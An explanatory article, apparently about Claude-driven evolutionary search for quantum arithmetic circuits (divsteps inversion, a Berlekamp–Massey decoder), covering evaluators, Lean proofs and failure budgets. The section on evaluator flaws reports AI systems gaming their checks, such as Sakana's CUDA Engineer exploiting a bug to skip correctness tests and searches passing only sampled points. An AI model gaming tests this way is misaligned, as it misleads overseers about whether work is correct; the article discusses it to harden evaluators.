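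Similar problems can last a long time in ordinary software. *A long division story* (Kaluđerović, 2026) describes a mistake in Algorithm D, the long-division method in Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*, a standard reference for programmers. The method had passed as correct for decades and had a published proof. Kaluđerović thought the proof treated a special case strangely and tried to prove the theorem himself. His failed attempt gave him a counterexample. Examining why a method should work, as he did, can lead to a bad input that random testing would be very unlikely to find.

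### Failures in a long computation

The algorithm that attacks elliptic-curve cryptography adds points many times, and each addition can fail. The simplest version processes two 256-bit numbers one bit at a time, which takes 512 additions. Processing 16 bits at a time and looking up multiples in a table reduces this to 32, and shortcuts at the beginning and end reduce it to 28.

If each addition fails on a fraction ε of its inputs, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in m additions is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ. With ε = 0.02%, this chance is 0.6% for 28 additions and 10% for 512. The adapted circuit from the challenge has a failure rate of 0.191%, so its chance of at least one failure in 28 additions is 5%.

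On a quantum computer, each basis state goes through its own sequence of additions, so these percentages are the shares of the superposition that end up wrong. The wrong parts no longer interfere properly with the rest, which lowers the chance of a useful final measurement. A loss of a few percent is acceptable here because the user can check the key and run the algorithm again. But the acceptable failure rate per call depends on the number of calls. The same 0.02% would be far too high for an operation that a program calls 10,000 times, because about 86% of the superposition would then contain at least one failure.

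The number of calls also depends on whether the circuit fits the efficient version of the algorithm. In the point-addition test, the second point is a known constant, as in the 512-addition version. With table lookups, the second point is in superposition too, so the circuit needs extra qubits and gates. The organizers' adaptation of the best circuit in the challenge added only 11 qubits but increased the number of Toffoli gates by about 30%. The evaluator's figures don't include any such adaptation.

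### What the Lean proof covers

A proof can cover all 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, while testing covers only a sample. The divsteps design for modular inversion comes with Lean proofs, and 林 reports that their scope is documented.

One result concerns branch recovery. At each step, divsteps takes one of several branches depending on the current numbers, and a reversible circuit must be able to undo that choice. The new design works out some of the earlier choices from the numbers that remain, so it doesn't have to store all of them. The proof shows that the mathematical rule for this is correct. Tests alone would have been weak evidence, because a rule that passed every small test could still have failed at full size. According to Antipov, Claude's first rules for branch recovery worked only on small examples.

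The other result, a worst-case bound of 590 steps, doesn't guarantee that the published circuit will finish, because that circuit stops after 533. Its reliability therefore depends on how many inputs need more than 533 steps. An ordinary program can estimate this by running divsteps on hundreds of millions of random numbers, without simulating any gates. That would give a much more precise figure than the 100,000 circuit tests.

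The documentation also says that the proofs do not cover the complete quantum circuit or its resource count. The theorems would remain true even if the Python program connected a gate to the wrong qubit, made a register one bit too short or left out a phase correction. The evaluator's tests are meant to find such mistakes. The proofs cover the underlying arithmetic for all inputs, while the tests cover the actual gates for a sample of inputs.

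Someone who wants to rely on the proofs needs to check the theorem statements and their definitions, but doesn't need to follow every line of the proofs. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, explains that once a theorem is stated correctly, it matters only that a proof exists, because a computer has checked it. If the Lean files defined a divstep slightly differently from the circuit, the proof would be valid but would be about a different calculation.

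Proving the whole circuit correct would be much more work. Langley cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, whose developers spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the software. Language models are making such proofs easier. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which agents prove both the correctness and the resource use of their quantum programs. But proving that the 533-step circuit stays within its failure budget would also require a bound on the number of inputs that need more steps, which is probably harder than proving that 590 steps are always enough.

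### Flaws in the evaluator itself

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator works as intended. If it has a bug, a search may find a way to get a good score without solving the problem. This can happen even if the search isn't designed to find bugs, because it keeps whatever scores well, and a candidate that benefits from a bug may score better than any that doesn't.

This happened to Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer rewrote programs for graphics chips to make them faster, and the company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users who ran the code soon found that one program was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory bug in the evaluation code that in some cases let a program avoid the correctness check.

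The mathematicians Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner ran into a subtler problem in 2025, when they applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs automatically, to dozens of mathematical problems. Some of these problems require a condition to hold everywhere, for example that a function is never negative. When an evaluator checked the condition at only a finite number of points, the search sometimes produced functions that met it at those points and broke it in between. The code worked as written, but it checked a weaker condition than the problem required. Testing a circuit on a sample of inputs has the same weakness, although random inputs are much harder to exploit than fixed ones.

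Gu and colleagues call their evaluator independent because it is separate from the model. Sakana's kind of problem is less likely here because a list of gates can't read the evaluator's memory or skip a check. The Python program that generates the list is riskier because it is ordinary code, so the evaluator has to run it where the program can't reach the answers or the scoring code.

Separating the programs doesn't protect against mistakes in the evaluator's own rules. For example, if the simulator left out the sign change after a measurement, it would pass circuits with missing phase corrections, and fresh inputs wouldn't help because the same mistake would affect every test. If the gate counter missed one type of gate, the search would probably use that gate wherever it could. The best protection against both is a second simulator and counter, written by someone else from the specification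 and run on the published gate lists. A sudden large improvement in the score is also a good reason to check how the circuit achieved it before trusting the number.

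## How the search proposes, keeps and improves designs

In the October work, Claude proposed the circuits, since the evaluator can reject a bad circuit but can't suggest a better one. The search ran on OpenEvolve, an open-source program built for this kind of search. A user gives OpenEvolve a starting program and an evaluator. It then stores each candidate with its score and selects which earlier designs to show the model next.

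In outline, the search works like this:

```
store = { starting program }

repeat until the time or budget runs out:
    for each line of search, in parallel:
        examples = some earlier designs from the store, with their scores
        session  = a new Claude session (specification, examples)

        while the session lasts:
            Claude chooses or revises an architecture
            Claude edits its program and runs it
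            Claude compares its results with the reference function
            Claude may hand part of the work to a subagent

        result = evaluator(candidate)     # errors, or a score if it passes
        add the candidate and its result to the store

return the passing candidate with the lowest score
```

Gu and colleagues call this an evolutionary framework. As in breeding, new designs are variations on earlier ones, and better designs get more descendants. Biological mutations are random, but Claude can read a design, work out which stage needs the most qubits and change that stage on purpose.

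### Inside a round

Each round starts a new model session, so Claude has no memory of earlier rounds beyond what the prompt contains. It first chooses the circuit's architecture, meaning which algorithm to use, how to represent the numbers, and when to clear intermediate values. Then it writes the program that generates the gates.

Claude can test an idea before building the circuit. For example, if it suspects that a register never needs more than 260 bits, it can write the arithmetic as ordinary Python, run it on a million inputs, compare the answers with the reference function and check the largest value that occurs. This takes seconds and involves no gates, so Claude loses little work if the idea fails.

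A subagent is another model session with a narrower task, such as finding a way to multiply by one particular constant using fewer resources. It works separately and returns its result, so the main session doesn't have to keep every failed attempt at that smaller problem in its context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

Editing a program instead of a list of gates also makes large changes easy. If a circuit repeats a step 533 times, Claude can change all 533 copies by editing one line in the function that generates the step. A search that edited gates individually would have to make thousands of coordinated changes, and the circuit would be wrong until the last one.

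A closely related system from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light shows the same arrangement in more detail. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026) searched for circuits that operate on error-corrected data without letting a small fault grow into a large one. Their model writes a Python function and can call the verifier any number of times before submitting. It therefore fixes ordinary mistakes within the round, and the store mostly receives designs that might be worth building on.

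### Where the method came from

The outer loop, with its store of scored programs, is an older method than the sessions that run inside it. Google DeepMind introduced the loop in December 2023 with FunSearch, which looked for new results in mathematics. FunSearch's language model wrote one short function at a time and couldn't run it. An evaluator scored each function, and the best ones went into later prompts. Most attempts were useless, so a search could take millions of them, but the evaluator discarded the failures automatically. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with no three in a line, and one search found a larger cap set in eight dimensions than mathematicians had known.

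Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) extended the method from single functions to whole programs. It also used stronger models, which needed thousands of attempts where FunSearch had needed millions. Other researchers soon adapted OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, to quantum computing. *AI-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Autonomous Quantum Algorithm Discovery*, for example, describes a version connected to a fast circuit simulator.

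The early quantum searches were small. *Quantum State Preparation via Large-Language-Model-Driven Evolution* (2025) used FunSearch to design circuits that prepare the lowest-energy state of a chain of magnetic spins. For a chain of nine spins, it found a circuit with a fidelity of 0.982, where 1 is a perfect match. A classical computer can easily simulate nine qubits in full, while the October search produced circuits with about a hundred times as many qubits.

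### Which designs to keep

The simplest rule is to keep a candidate only if it beats the current best. Crichigno and Flammia (2026), in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, call a search with this rule an autoresearch loop. It is easy to run, and the best score never gets worse. But a new architecture often starts out worse than an old one that has been through many rounds of improvement, and this rule discards it before anyone knows how good it could become.

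In Crichigno and Flammia's own results, a design that scored worse than the best standard method led to one that beat it. Crichigno works at Phasecraft, a quantum software company, and Flammia at Phasecraft and Virginia Tech. They set AI agents to find better ways of representing electrons on qubits. The score adds up how many qubits each term in the energy formula acts on, so lower is better. On the largest lattice, with 225 sites, the best standard method scored 12,020. The first agent's submission arranged the sites in a tree that followed the geometry of the lattice, and it scored worse than that. Later agents built on its code, and five further submissions, each adding one idea, brought the score down to 10,749. Each agent kept only the best version of its own program, but the public registry kept every verified submission, so other agents could still use the tree.

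OpenEvolve divides its candidates into separate populations called islands. Each candidate competes mainly with others on its island, so a promising new candidate isn't lost early because it can't yet beat the best design in the whole search. By default the software spreads its work evenly over the islands, but a user can supply a different rule, such as one based on each island's best score or diversity. In Lahiri and Marquardt's system, the best programs migrate to neighbouring islands at intervals, which lets a useful trick found on one island reach a design on another that needs it. If they migrate too often, every island ends up working on the same design.

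Keeping earlier improvements also greatly reduces the number of attempts the search needs. Suppose a good circuit requires ten improvements in sequence, and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of finding the next. The search takes about 100 attempts on average if it keeps each improvement, but about ten billion if it starts from nothing every time, because it must then find all ten in a single attempt. The real numbers will differ, but the gap grows exponentially with the number of improvements.

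*Quantum Circuit Generation via test-time learning with large language models* (2026) supports this with an experiment on a simpler problem, searching for circuits that produce strongly entangled states. The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time. Without a memory of earlier attempts, the search became independent sampling and needed too many evaluations to be feasible. Removing the rule that restarted the search from its best design had a comparatively minor effect. If the same holds for arithmetic circuits, seeing a range of earlier attempts matters more than always continuing from the best one. But arithmetic circuits are much longer, and a model can't easily rebuild a good one from scratch, so restarting from the best design may matter more there.

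The ranking also steers the search. Lahiri and Marquardt rank circuits first by the number of faults that do serious damage without triggering a warning, and compare running time only between circuits that tie on that count, so a faster circuit never beats one with fewer such faults. Gu and colleagues' product of Toffoli gates and qubits allows trades between the two. Crichigno and Flammia avoid combining measures into one number because a search may then improve one by worsening another, but designers of arithmetic circuits often want that trade.

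### Fresh sessions or one long session

A long session is useful because the model's context still contains its reasons for each part of a design, the alternatives it tried and where they failed. But the context also fills up with old code and error messages. After hours on one architecture, the model tends to keep repairing it, because nearly everything in its context concerns that architecture.

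In a fresh session, Claude sees only the designs and their scores, so it can drop an approach it was attached to in the previous session, but it can also repeat a mistake it had already understood. Suppose Claude spends an hour in one session discovering that a shorter register breaks the phase correction. If only the code carries over, Claude may decide in the next session that the register looks too long and shorten it again.

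Written notes are the usual remedy. Lahiri and Marquardt instruct their model to keep scratchpad notes, which go into the prompt for the next generation, and Crichigno and Flammia store each agent's notes beside its code. But if a session abandons a good idea because of a bug and records that it doesn't work, later sessions may never try the idea again. So notes are more useful if they record the test that failed as well as the conclusion.

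Work on ordinary software suggests that a large project can be completed even if the agents working on it keep changing. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (Cheng, 2026) describes Genesis, a system in which short-lived agents propose changes to a lasting project and only accepted changes remain. Genesis started with no compiler code and produced a C compiler of about 250,000 lines in just over 120 hours, using more than 1,000 agent sessions and $44 of model time. The compiler passed all of one test suite and most of two others. The result doesn't show whether one long-lived agent would have done worse.

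Google DeepMind's system for verified quantum programs shares much more between agents. Kohli describes teams of agents writing up their results in wikis and discussing ideas at organized conferences. An agent can then learn a general lesson that no single program shows, such as why a whole class of designs uses too many qubits. But this sharing also risks making all the agents agree too early. Separate sessions that see only a few designs share less but are less likely to adopt each other's assumptions.

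### Parallel lines and familiar designs

Claude tended toward familiar approaches, according to Anthropic. This is unsurprising because standard methods appear often in the published literature it was trained on. In the search for entangled states, the best circuits also often resembled a well-known family called graph states. The experimenters attribute this partly to the model's prior knowledge and partly to how they measured entanglement.

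Familiar designs often help the search. A standard adder is standard because it works, and a search that reinvented addition every time would make no progress. Familiar designs become a problem when refining the standard architecture can't lower its score below some limit. Each round still lowers the score slightly, but nothing in the feedback shows that a different architecture would do far better.

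The October search worked on several approaches at the same time to counter this tendency. If, for example, each line of search has a 30% chance of starting with the right architecture and never changes it, the chance that at least one of four independent lines has the right one is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). For the same total effort, however, each of the four lines gets only a quarter of the rounds to refine its design.

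But copies of the same model aren't really independent. If Claude chooses the familiar architecture in 95% of fresh starts, all four lines will be versions of that one idea about 81% of the time. Adding more copies helps slowly. Making the lines differ on purpose is more effective, either by showing them different earlier designs or by telling some of them to avoid the current leader's method. 林 reports that the researchers also occasionally asked Claude to explore more widely.

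### What the model learns from a failure

When a circuit fails, a bare score gives the model little help in finding the error. In the earlier five-qubit example, the circuit that didn't clear its workspace still gave the right output for all 16 inputs. If the evaluator returned only "fail", Claude might start looking for a mistake in the output. A message that s still holds 1 whenever a and b are both 1 would point almost directly to the missing gate. In a circuit with four million Toffoli gates, knowing which register was wrong, and on which input, can save a whole session of searching.

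The October evaluator returned errors as well as a score. Crichigno and Flammia built theirs to return a diagnosis even for badly formed submissions. Before the search began, they tested it on deliberately broken solutions to check that it rejected each one for the right reason. These tests exposed a serious bug in the first version of one verifier, which compared only the phases, so a circuit that skipped uncomputation would have passed with half the resources. They fixed the bug before recording any scores.

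Partial credit also makes failures informative. Lahiri and Marquardt's circuits contain measurements with random outcomes, and a valid circuit must reach its target for every combination of outcomes. An invalid circuit gets a higher rating the more combinations it succeeds on, so the ratings show whether the search is getting closer before it finds a valid circuit. A pass-or-fail score would rate a circuit with one misplaced gate the same as one that is entirely wrong.

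Some evidence suggests that richer feedback helps, but the benefit depends on the task. In the experiment on entangled states, removing the message that showed the model how its score had changed made the results vary much more between runs, and several runs ended with low scores. The same method reached a near-perfect score on a 20-qubit problem without any feedback, perhaps because the model could already produce a good construction.

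Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Quantum Software Automation*, tried plain OpenEvolve on software that reduces the effects of noise in quantum computations. In 100 iterations it found three improvements, the best of which cut running time by 19.9%. They blamed this partly on sparse feedback, since the model saw its code and a final reward but not how the code behaved. Their own version added a summary of each circuit and snapshots of the program's state as it ran. It cut running time by at least 96.8% relative to earlier methods, but the improvement can't be credited to feedback alone, because they also changed the tests and the reward, and the comparison used a different starting point.

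If the evaluator names an input on which a circuit fails, the model may add a special case for that input without fixing the general mistake. Drawing new inputs each time guards against this. Wan and colleagues found a related problem when they scored programs on a fixed sample of circuits to save time. One final program earned a reward of 0.36 on the sample but −0.08 on the full set. They got better results by sampling circuits of the size that had been hardest for the search, which was 22 qubits in their case.

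### An empty start or a human design

The search also needs a first program. Participants in the open challenge on point addition began with a working circuit and tried to improve it. Starting with a working circuit guarantees a valid candidate, so the model can spend its first round on improvements. But it also shows the model one architecture in full detail, which makes the model even more likely to propose a familiar approach.

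Starting with an empty function leaves the choice open. The search may then take a long time to find anything that passes, but for arithmetic a crude solution is easy to write. The circuit can keep every intermediate value, copy the answer to fresh qubits and then uncompute everything else, which is correct but very wasteful. A capable model can produce such a circuit for a simple function in its first session, so an empty start is less of a drawback than it would have been for FunSearch, whose model couldn't run its own code.

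The model can also be given advice, which is more than a bare specification but less than a complete circuit. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Circuit Optimization with LLMs under a Structured Guideline*, collected known techniques for reducing the size of quantum circuits and used them to guide language models in building circuits for attacks on ciphers. With such a list, the model does not have to rediscover the techniques but still chooses the architecture. Because the list can include only what people already know, it is more useful for finding a good circuit for a new cipher than for finding a new kind of circuit. With enough model time, a cautious researcher would run some lines from an empty start and others from the best human design, and use the scores to choose between them.

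### How this differs from rewriting a circuit

Conventional optimizers use rewriting rules that keep a circuit correct but also close to its original design, so they miss improvements such as better multiplication methods. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers by the school method takes 256² = 65,536 single-bit products. Karatsuba's method splits each number in half and replaces four half-size multiplications with three, which reduces the count to 3 × 128² = 49,152 but requires a few extra additions. A series of small changes that keep the circuit correct can turn the first circuit into the second, but the series is very long, and most of the circuits along the way are worse than the original. An optimizer that looks for small gains is therefore unlikely to follow it. Claude can write Karatsuba's method directly, and the evaluator judges the circuit regardless of how it was derived.

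AlphaTensor-Quantum, which Google DeepMind, Quantinuum and others published in March 2025, is a more powerful optimizer of a given circuit. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by playing a game many times, to reduce the number of T gates. The game depends on an identity for the CCZ gate, which flips the sign when three bits a, b and c are all 1:

4abc = a + b + c − (a⊕b) − (a⊕c) − (b⊕c) + (a⊕b⊕c)

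Here ⊕ is XOR. A T gate adds an eighth of a turn to the phase when its qubit is 1, and four eighths make the half turn that flips a sign. Each of the seven terms on the right corresponds to one T gate or its inverse, so a CCZ gate takes seven T gates if the circuit uses no measurements.

Two CCZ gates, one on a, b and c and the other on a, b and d, need 14 T gates if built separately. Three terms (a, b and a⊕b) appear in both expansions, and two T gates on the same term combine into a Clifford gate, which leaves eight T gates. But the pair flips the sign exactly when a and b are both 1 and c differs from d, so a single CCZ on a, b and c⊕d does the same with seven. AlphaTensor-Quantum represents the whole non-Clifford part of a circuit as a three-dimensional array of bits and searches for the smallest set of terms that reproduces it. The seven-gate solution is easy to find here, but finding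 the smallest set is very hard when there are hundreds of terms.

This approach matched the best hand-designed circuits on several problems. In one kind of finite-field arithmetic, it found a multiplication method similar to Karatsuba's by working on the function as a whole instead of rewriting a few gates at a time. This shows that an optimizer that preserves the function can sometimes discover a new algorithm.

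AlphaTensor-Quantum guarantees that the function stays exactly the same, so it can't use a failure budget. For example, it couldn't have shortened divsteps from 590 repeats to 533. It also minimizes T gates without trying to save qubits, whereas the October score counts both. Claude's search can change the algorithm, number format, number of repeats and cleanup schedule together, but it has to rely on tests to check whether the result still works.

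A researcher could use a language model to choose the architecture and then run an optimizer on the finished list of gates. The optimized circuit would contain T gates, which introduce phases of an eighth of a turn, and an evaluator that records only a plus or minus sign can't represent those phases. Checking the final circuit would require either a more capable simulator or a proof that the optimizer had preserved the circuit's function.

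## Two designs traced from first attempt to final circuit

In two of the October designs, Claude changed the algorithm inside the circuit as well as the gates. For modular inversion, it found a way to run divsteps without storing the algorithm's whole history. For the decoder in DQI, it replaced the earlier design's central algorithm, then gave up a little reliability to save a lot of memory.

### Inverting a number with divsteps

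To invert x modulo a prime p, divsteps works on two integers, f and g, and a small counter δ. They start at f = p, g = x and δ = 1. Each step takes one of three branches:

- Halve: if g is even, replace g by g/2 and add 1 to δ.
- Add: if g is odd and δ is zero or negative, replace g by (g + f)/2 and add 1 to δ.
- Swap: if g is odd and δ is positive, the old g becomes the new f, (g − f)/2 becomes the new g, and 1 − δ becomes the new δ.

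Because f is always odd, the halving never leaves a fraction. After enough steps g reaches 0, and f is then 1 or −1.

To get the inverse, the method also has to record how f and g depend on x. It can do this with two more integers, D and E, which start at 0 and 1. Halving doubles D. Adding doubles D and then adds the new D to E. Swapping replaces D with E and E with E − 2D, using the old values of both. After n steps, f equals D·x/2ⁿ⁻¹ modulo p, so if f has reached 1, the inverse of x is D/2ⁿ⁻¹.

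With p = 7 and x = 5, this takes six steps:

| Step | Branch | δ | f | g | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | swap | 0 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | add | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | halve | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | swap | −1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| 5 | halve | 0 | 1 | −1 | 6 | −5 |
| 6 | add | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 7 |

The inverse of 5 is 12/2⁵ = 12/32. Modulo 7, 12 is 5 and 32 is 4. Dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by 2, so the result is 5 × 2 = 10 ≡ 3. This is correct because 3 × 5 = 15 ≡ 1 modulo 7.

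The method suits a quantum circuit for two reasons. First, the choice of branch depends only on the last bit of g and the sign of a counter about ten bits long, so the circuit never has to compare two 256-bit numbers. Second, extra steps don't change the result. Once g is 0, each further step leaves f and g unchanged and doubles D, which cancels the extra factor of 2 in the divisor. A circuit can therefore run the same number of steps for every input and divide by the same known power of 2 at the end.

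### Why a step is hard to undo

The difficulty is reversibility. With p = 7, the inputs 1 and 3 both reach δ = 1, f = −1, g = −1 after four steps. One step earlier, g was −1 for the input 1 and the method added, while g was −2 for the input 3 and the method halved. A circuit that holds only δ, f and g can't run the step backwards, because their values are now the same in both cases.

Recording which of the three branches was taken at each step would solve this, but it takes two qubits per step. The 533 steps would therefore need 1,066 qubits, more than the entire 935-qubit circuit.

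Human designers had faced this problem with other inversion methods. The circuit in *Quantum resource estimates for computing elliptic curve discrete logarithms* uses Kaliski's algorithm, which also works by halving and subtracting, and stores one qubit of history for each of up to 2n rounds, or 512 qubits for 256-bit numbers. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) describes a newer approach that came out of the open challenge on point addition. Its circuits record the decisions in a quantum transcript, compress it by combining consecutive rounds, and then replay it to update the other registers.

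### From guessed rules to a formula

Claude proposed working out the earlier branches from the numbers the circuit still holds. Each step of the reversible circuit computes a branch qubit, uses it to control the arithmetic, and then has to return it to zero. If the circuit can recompute the same bit from the *new* values, it can use the result to clear the qubit and reuse it in the next step.

One such rule in the example above is that D is odd after the swaps (steps 1 and 4) and even after every other step. This holds for every modulus. E starts at 1 and changes only by even amounts, so it stays odd. A swap copies E into D, which makes D odd, while the other two branches double D, which makes it even. A single CNOT from the last bit of D can therefore clear the qubit that recorded the swap, without any Toffoli gates.

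This parity rule is an illustration, not the formula Claude derived. It recovers only part of the history, because after a step without a swap the circuit still needs a record of whether it added or halved. A circuit using this rule would store one qubit per step instead of two, or six instead of twelve in the example.

If δ is now 2 or more, the last step must have been a halving. For smaller δ, it is not always true that the method added if E is now larger than D and halved otherwise. That rule works for every input modulo 3, but modulo 5 it fails for the input 1 at the fourth step, where the method added but D is 2 and E is −1.

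Claude's first rules had the same weakness. The tests could expose the failures but not supply the right rule. Antipov reports that Claude therefore analysed the arithmetic, derived new algebraic relations between the numbers, and used them to obtain a formula for recovering past steps. Claude tested the formula numerically and then wrote the proof in Lean.

That order saves effort because a numerical test can rule out a wrong formula in seconds, while a failed attempt to prove it might take hours. The evaluator did not require a proof, and having one did not improve the score.

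The score had more influence on how much of the history to recover. 林 reports that the published design recovers the branches that take few gates to recover and stores the others. For the 935-qubit circuit, removing one qubit from the peak improves the score as much as removing about 4,290 Toffoli gates. A recovery rule that compares two 256-bit numbers takes roughly 256 Toffoli gates, so it can improve the score even if it saves only one qubit. A rule that multiplies two such numbers would take about 65,000 by the schoolbook method, so storing the branch would be better. Changing which branches are recovered changes the mix of gates and qubits, which is why the repository contains several versions of the design.

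### Stopping after 533 steps

The number of steps until g reaches 0 depends on the input. Modulo 7, the input 2 takes four steps, the inputs 1, 3 and 4 take five, and the inputs 5 and 6 take six. A circuit that works for all of them must run six steps.

If it ran only five, the inputs 5 and 6 would fail in a way that is easy to miss. After five steps, f is already 1 for both, so D/2⁴ gives the correct inverse. But g is still −1, and a circuit that relies on g ending at 0 would leave that −1 in its workspace. With larger numbers, an input that needs many more steps than the circuit runs would usually give a wrong inverse as well.

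For 256-bit numbers, very few inputs need close to the worst case of 590 steps. Each step halves g, sometimes after an addition or subtraction, and over hundreds of steps, those that make more progress than average largely offset those that make less. An input needs more than 533 steps only if its progress is slower than average for most of the calculation. Claude's circuit therefore stops after 533 steps, which also eliminates any branch records that the last 57 would have needed.

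Here the evaluator's feedback directly indicated how to improve the circuit. Each step Claude removed lowered the score, and the number of failures showed how much of the allowance was left.

### What was new in the inversion circuit

Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published divsteps in 2019 for ordinary computers. They wanted a calculation that takes the same time for every input, because an attacker who measures a program's running time may learn something about a secret key. Divsteps therefore has a fixed number of similar steps, which a quantum circuit also needs.

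The worst-case figure wasn't new either. Programmers of libsecp256k1, the cryptography library used by Bitcoin, have relied on a bound of 590 steps since 2021 for a variant that starts δ at ½ instead of 1. Claude contributed a proof of the bound in Lean.

The idea of recovering a branch from later values also has a precedent. Kaliski's algorithm has four branches, so recording the branch directly would take two qubits per round. The 2017 circuit needs only one, because the parity of two of its registers narrows the four possibilities to two. The parity rule for D similarly narrows the possible branches in divsteps.

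Gu and colleagues describe divsteps as previously impractical for reversible *integer* arithmetic. Banegas, Bernstein, van Hoof and Lange had already used a polynomial version in 2020, in quantum circuits for a different family of elliptic curves. Polynomials over the bits 0 and 1 are easier to handle because adding them never produces a carry.

Claude's remaining contribution is still substantial. It found a recovery formula for the integer version and built an architecture around it that makes the saving in qubits worth the extra gates. Experts had been looking for better inversion circuits for years. *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* (2020), for example, considered several approaches and kept the 2017 circuit as the best. The formula is probably a modest piece of mathematics, but nobody had published a practical circuit of this kind without it.

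### What the decoder does in DQI

DQI searches for good approximate solutions to problems with many constraints. In the version relevant to the decoder, the task is to choose a polynomial over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which division works. Each point of the field has a set of acceptable values, and the polynomial should take an acceptable value at as many points as possible.

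*Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025) calculates the resources for a field of 4,096 elements, with 4,095 points and 2,016 acceptable values at each. A random polynomial takes an acceptable value at about 49% of the points. For a polynomial with 90 coefficients, the paper's formula implies that DQI reaches about 60% with a decoder that can correct 45 errors. Correcting more errors would raise that percentage.

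DQI needs an error-correcting code even though no message has been corrupted. The algorithm prepares a superposition of many error patterns, each paired with its *syndrome*, a short list of numbers calculated from the pattern. The amplitudes can interfere as intended only after the circuit has cleared the register that holds the error pattern. To clear it, the circuit must recompute the pattern from the syndrome, which is what a decoder does. Khattar and colleagues found that this uncomputation step dominates the algorithm's resource use.

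The code in question is a Reed–Solomon code, a type also used on CDs and in QR codes. An error has a location a and a size v, both elements of the field. The syndrome numbers are the sums of v, va, va², va³ and so on over all the errors. For instance, modulo 7, errors of size 1 at locations 2 and 3 give

1 + 1 = 2,  2 + 3 = 5,  4 + 9 = 13 = 6,  8 + 27 = 35 = 0

The decoder receives only the list 2, 5, 6, 0 and has to find both locations and both sizes.

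### From Euclid to Berlekamp–Massey

The earlier quantum design used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which finds the locations by repeatedly dividing polynomials. Usually the degree of the remainder falls by one each time, and every division has the same shape. But if the expected leading coefficient of a remainder is zero, the degree falls by two or more, and the next division is longer. *Improved quantum circuits for elliptic curve discrete logarithms* notes that the circuit for each division also depends on the input when the algorithm is used on integers.

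A fixed circuit can still run Euclid's algorithm, but it needs extra gates and controls so that inputs at different stages can go through the same operations. Khattar and colleagues developed such a version in 2025 and reduced its main memory to 2nb qubits for n coefficients of b bits each. Their most compact circuit has n = 70 and b = 12, so the main memory uses 1,680 of its 1,885 qubits.

Claude switched to the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which treats the syndrome as a sequence and looks for the shortest rule that predicts each number from the ones before. It starts by predicting 0. Each round compares the prediction with the next number and, if they differ, corrects the rule. The four numbers in the example lead to these rounds, all modulo 7:

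| Round | Actual number | Prediction | Difference | Corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 × previous |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 × previous |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 × previous + 2 × the one before |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 × previous + 1 × the one before |

The final rule gives the locations, which are the solutions of z² = 5z + 1 modulo 7, namely 2 and 3. The first two syndrome numbers then give the sizes. The two sizes add up to 2, and to 5 when each is multiplied by its location, so both must be 1.

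The algorithm runs one round for each syndrome number, whatever the errors are. Every round makes a prediction, compares it, and subtracts a multiple of an earlier rule. Some rounds also make the rule longer, so the circuit has to control that choice, but it never needs a division of unpredictable length. Claude could write one round in a Python program that generates gates, then repeat it. After several further changes, the number of gates in the most resource-intensive part of the decoder had fallen by a factor of about 12, according to Antipov.

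The evaluator made this change safer to try, because a mistake anywhere in the rewritten decoder could show up as an uncleared error pattern. But the model had to draw on its knowledge of decoding to choose Berlekamp–Massey.

### Room for one exception

In the example, the rule grew in rounds 1 and 3 and kept its length in rounds 2 and 4. This alternation is usual, but it breaks if a prediction happens to be correct in a round where the rule was due to grow. That happens in about 1 in 7 such rounds when working modulo 7, and in about 1 in 4,096 in the larger field.

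A circuit designed around the usual pattern needs qubits to store the information left by any exception, a round that doesn't fit the pattern. In the worst case, every round where an exception could occur would need its own storage, which would take hundreds of qubits. The final circuit reserves only 19, enough for one exception, which the 403 million simulations had shown to be sufficient in almost every run.

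A rough calculation shows why one space helps so much, assuming that the exceptional values come from these broken alternations. With 90 syndrome numbers, the rule is due to grow in about 45 rounds. If each has an independent 1 in 4,096 chance of an exception, then:

| Exceptions the circuit can store | Approximate failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 90 |
| 1 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 4.5 million |

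The middle figure is of the same order of magnitude as the 1 in 10,000 that Claude measured. The estimate may also explain the number 19, because an element of this field takes 12 qubits and recording which of up to 128 rounds it belongs to takes 7 more.

The calculation assumes the exceptions are independent, but they may not be, because one broken alternation changes what happens in later rounds. If exceptions tended to come in pairs, one space would help much less. The simulations could settle this without a theory of how the exceptions arise.

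The failure allowance again determined how large the saving could be. If the task had allowed no failures, Claude would have needed the worst-case memory or a different design. If it had allowed one failure in a million, the estimate suggests that two spaces would have been enough, which would have added perhaps another 19 qubits. Allowing 1% of runs to fail would almost have removed the need for any space.

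### What was new in the decoder

Elwyn Berlekamp and James Massey developed their algorithm in the late 1960s, and it has long been a standard way to decode Reed–Solomon codes. *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (2024), the paper that introduced DQI, already gives a decoding procedure based on it. The Berlekamp–Massey stage was the obvious one to improve because the paper estimates that it takes about N² multiplications for a code of length N, while the later stages need only about N log N.

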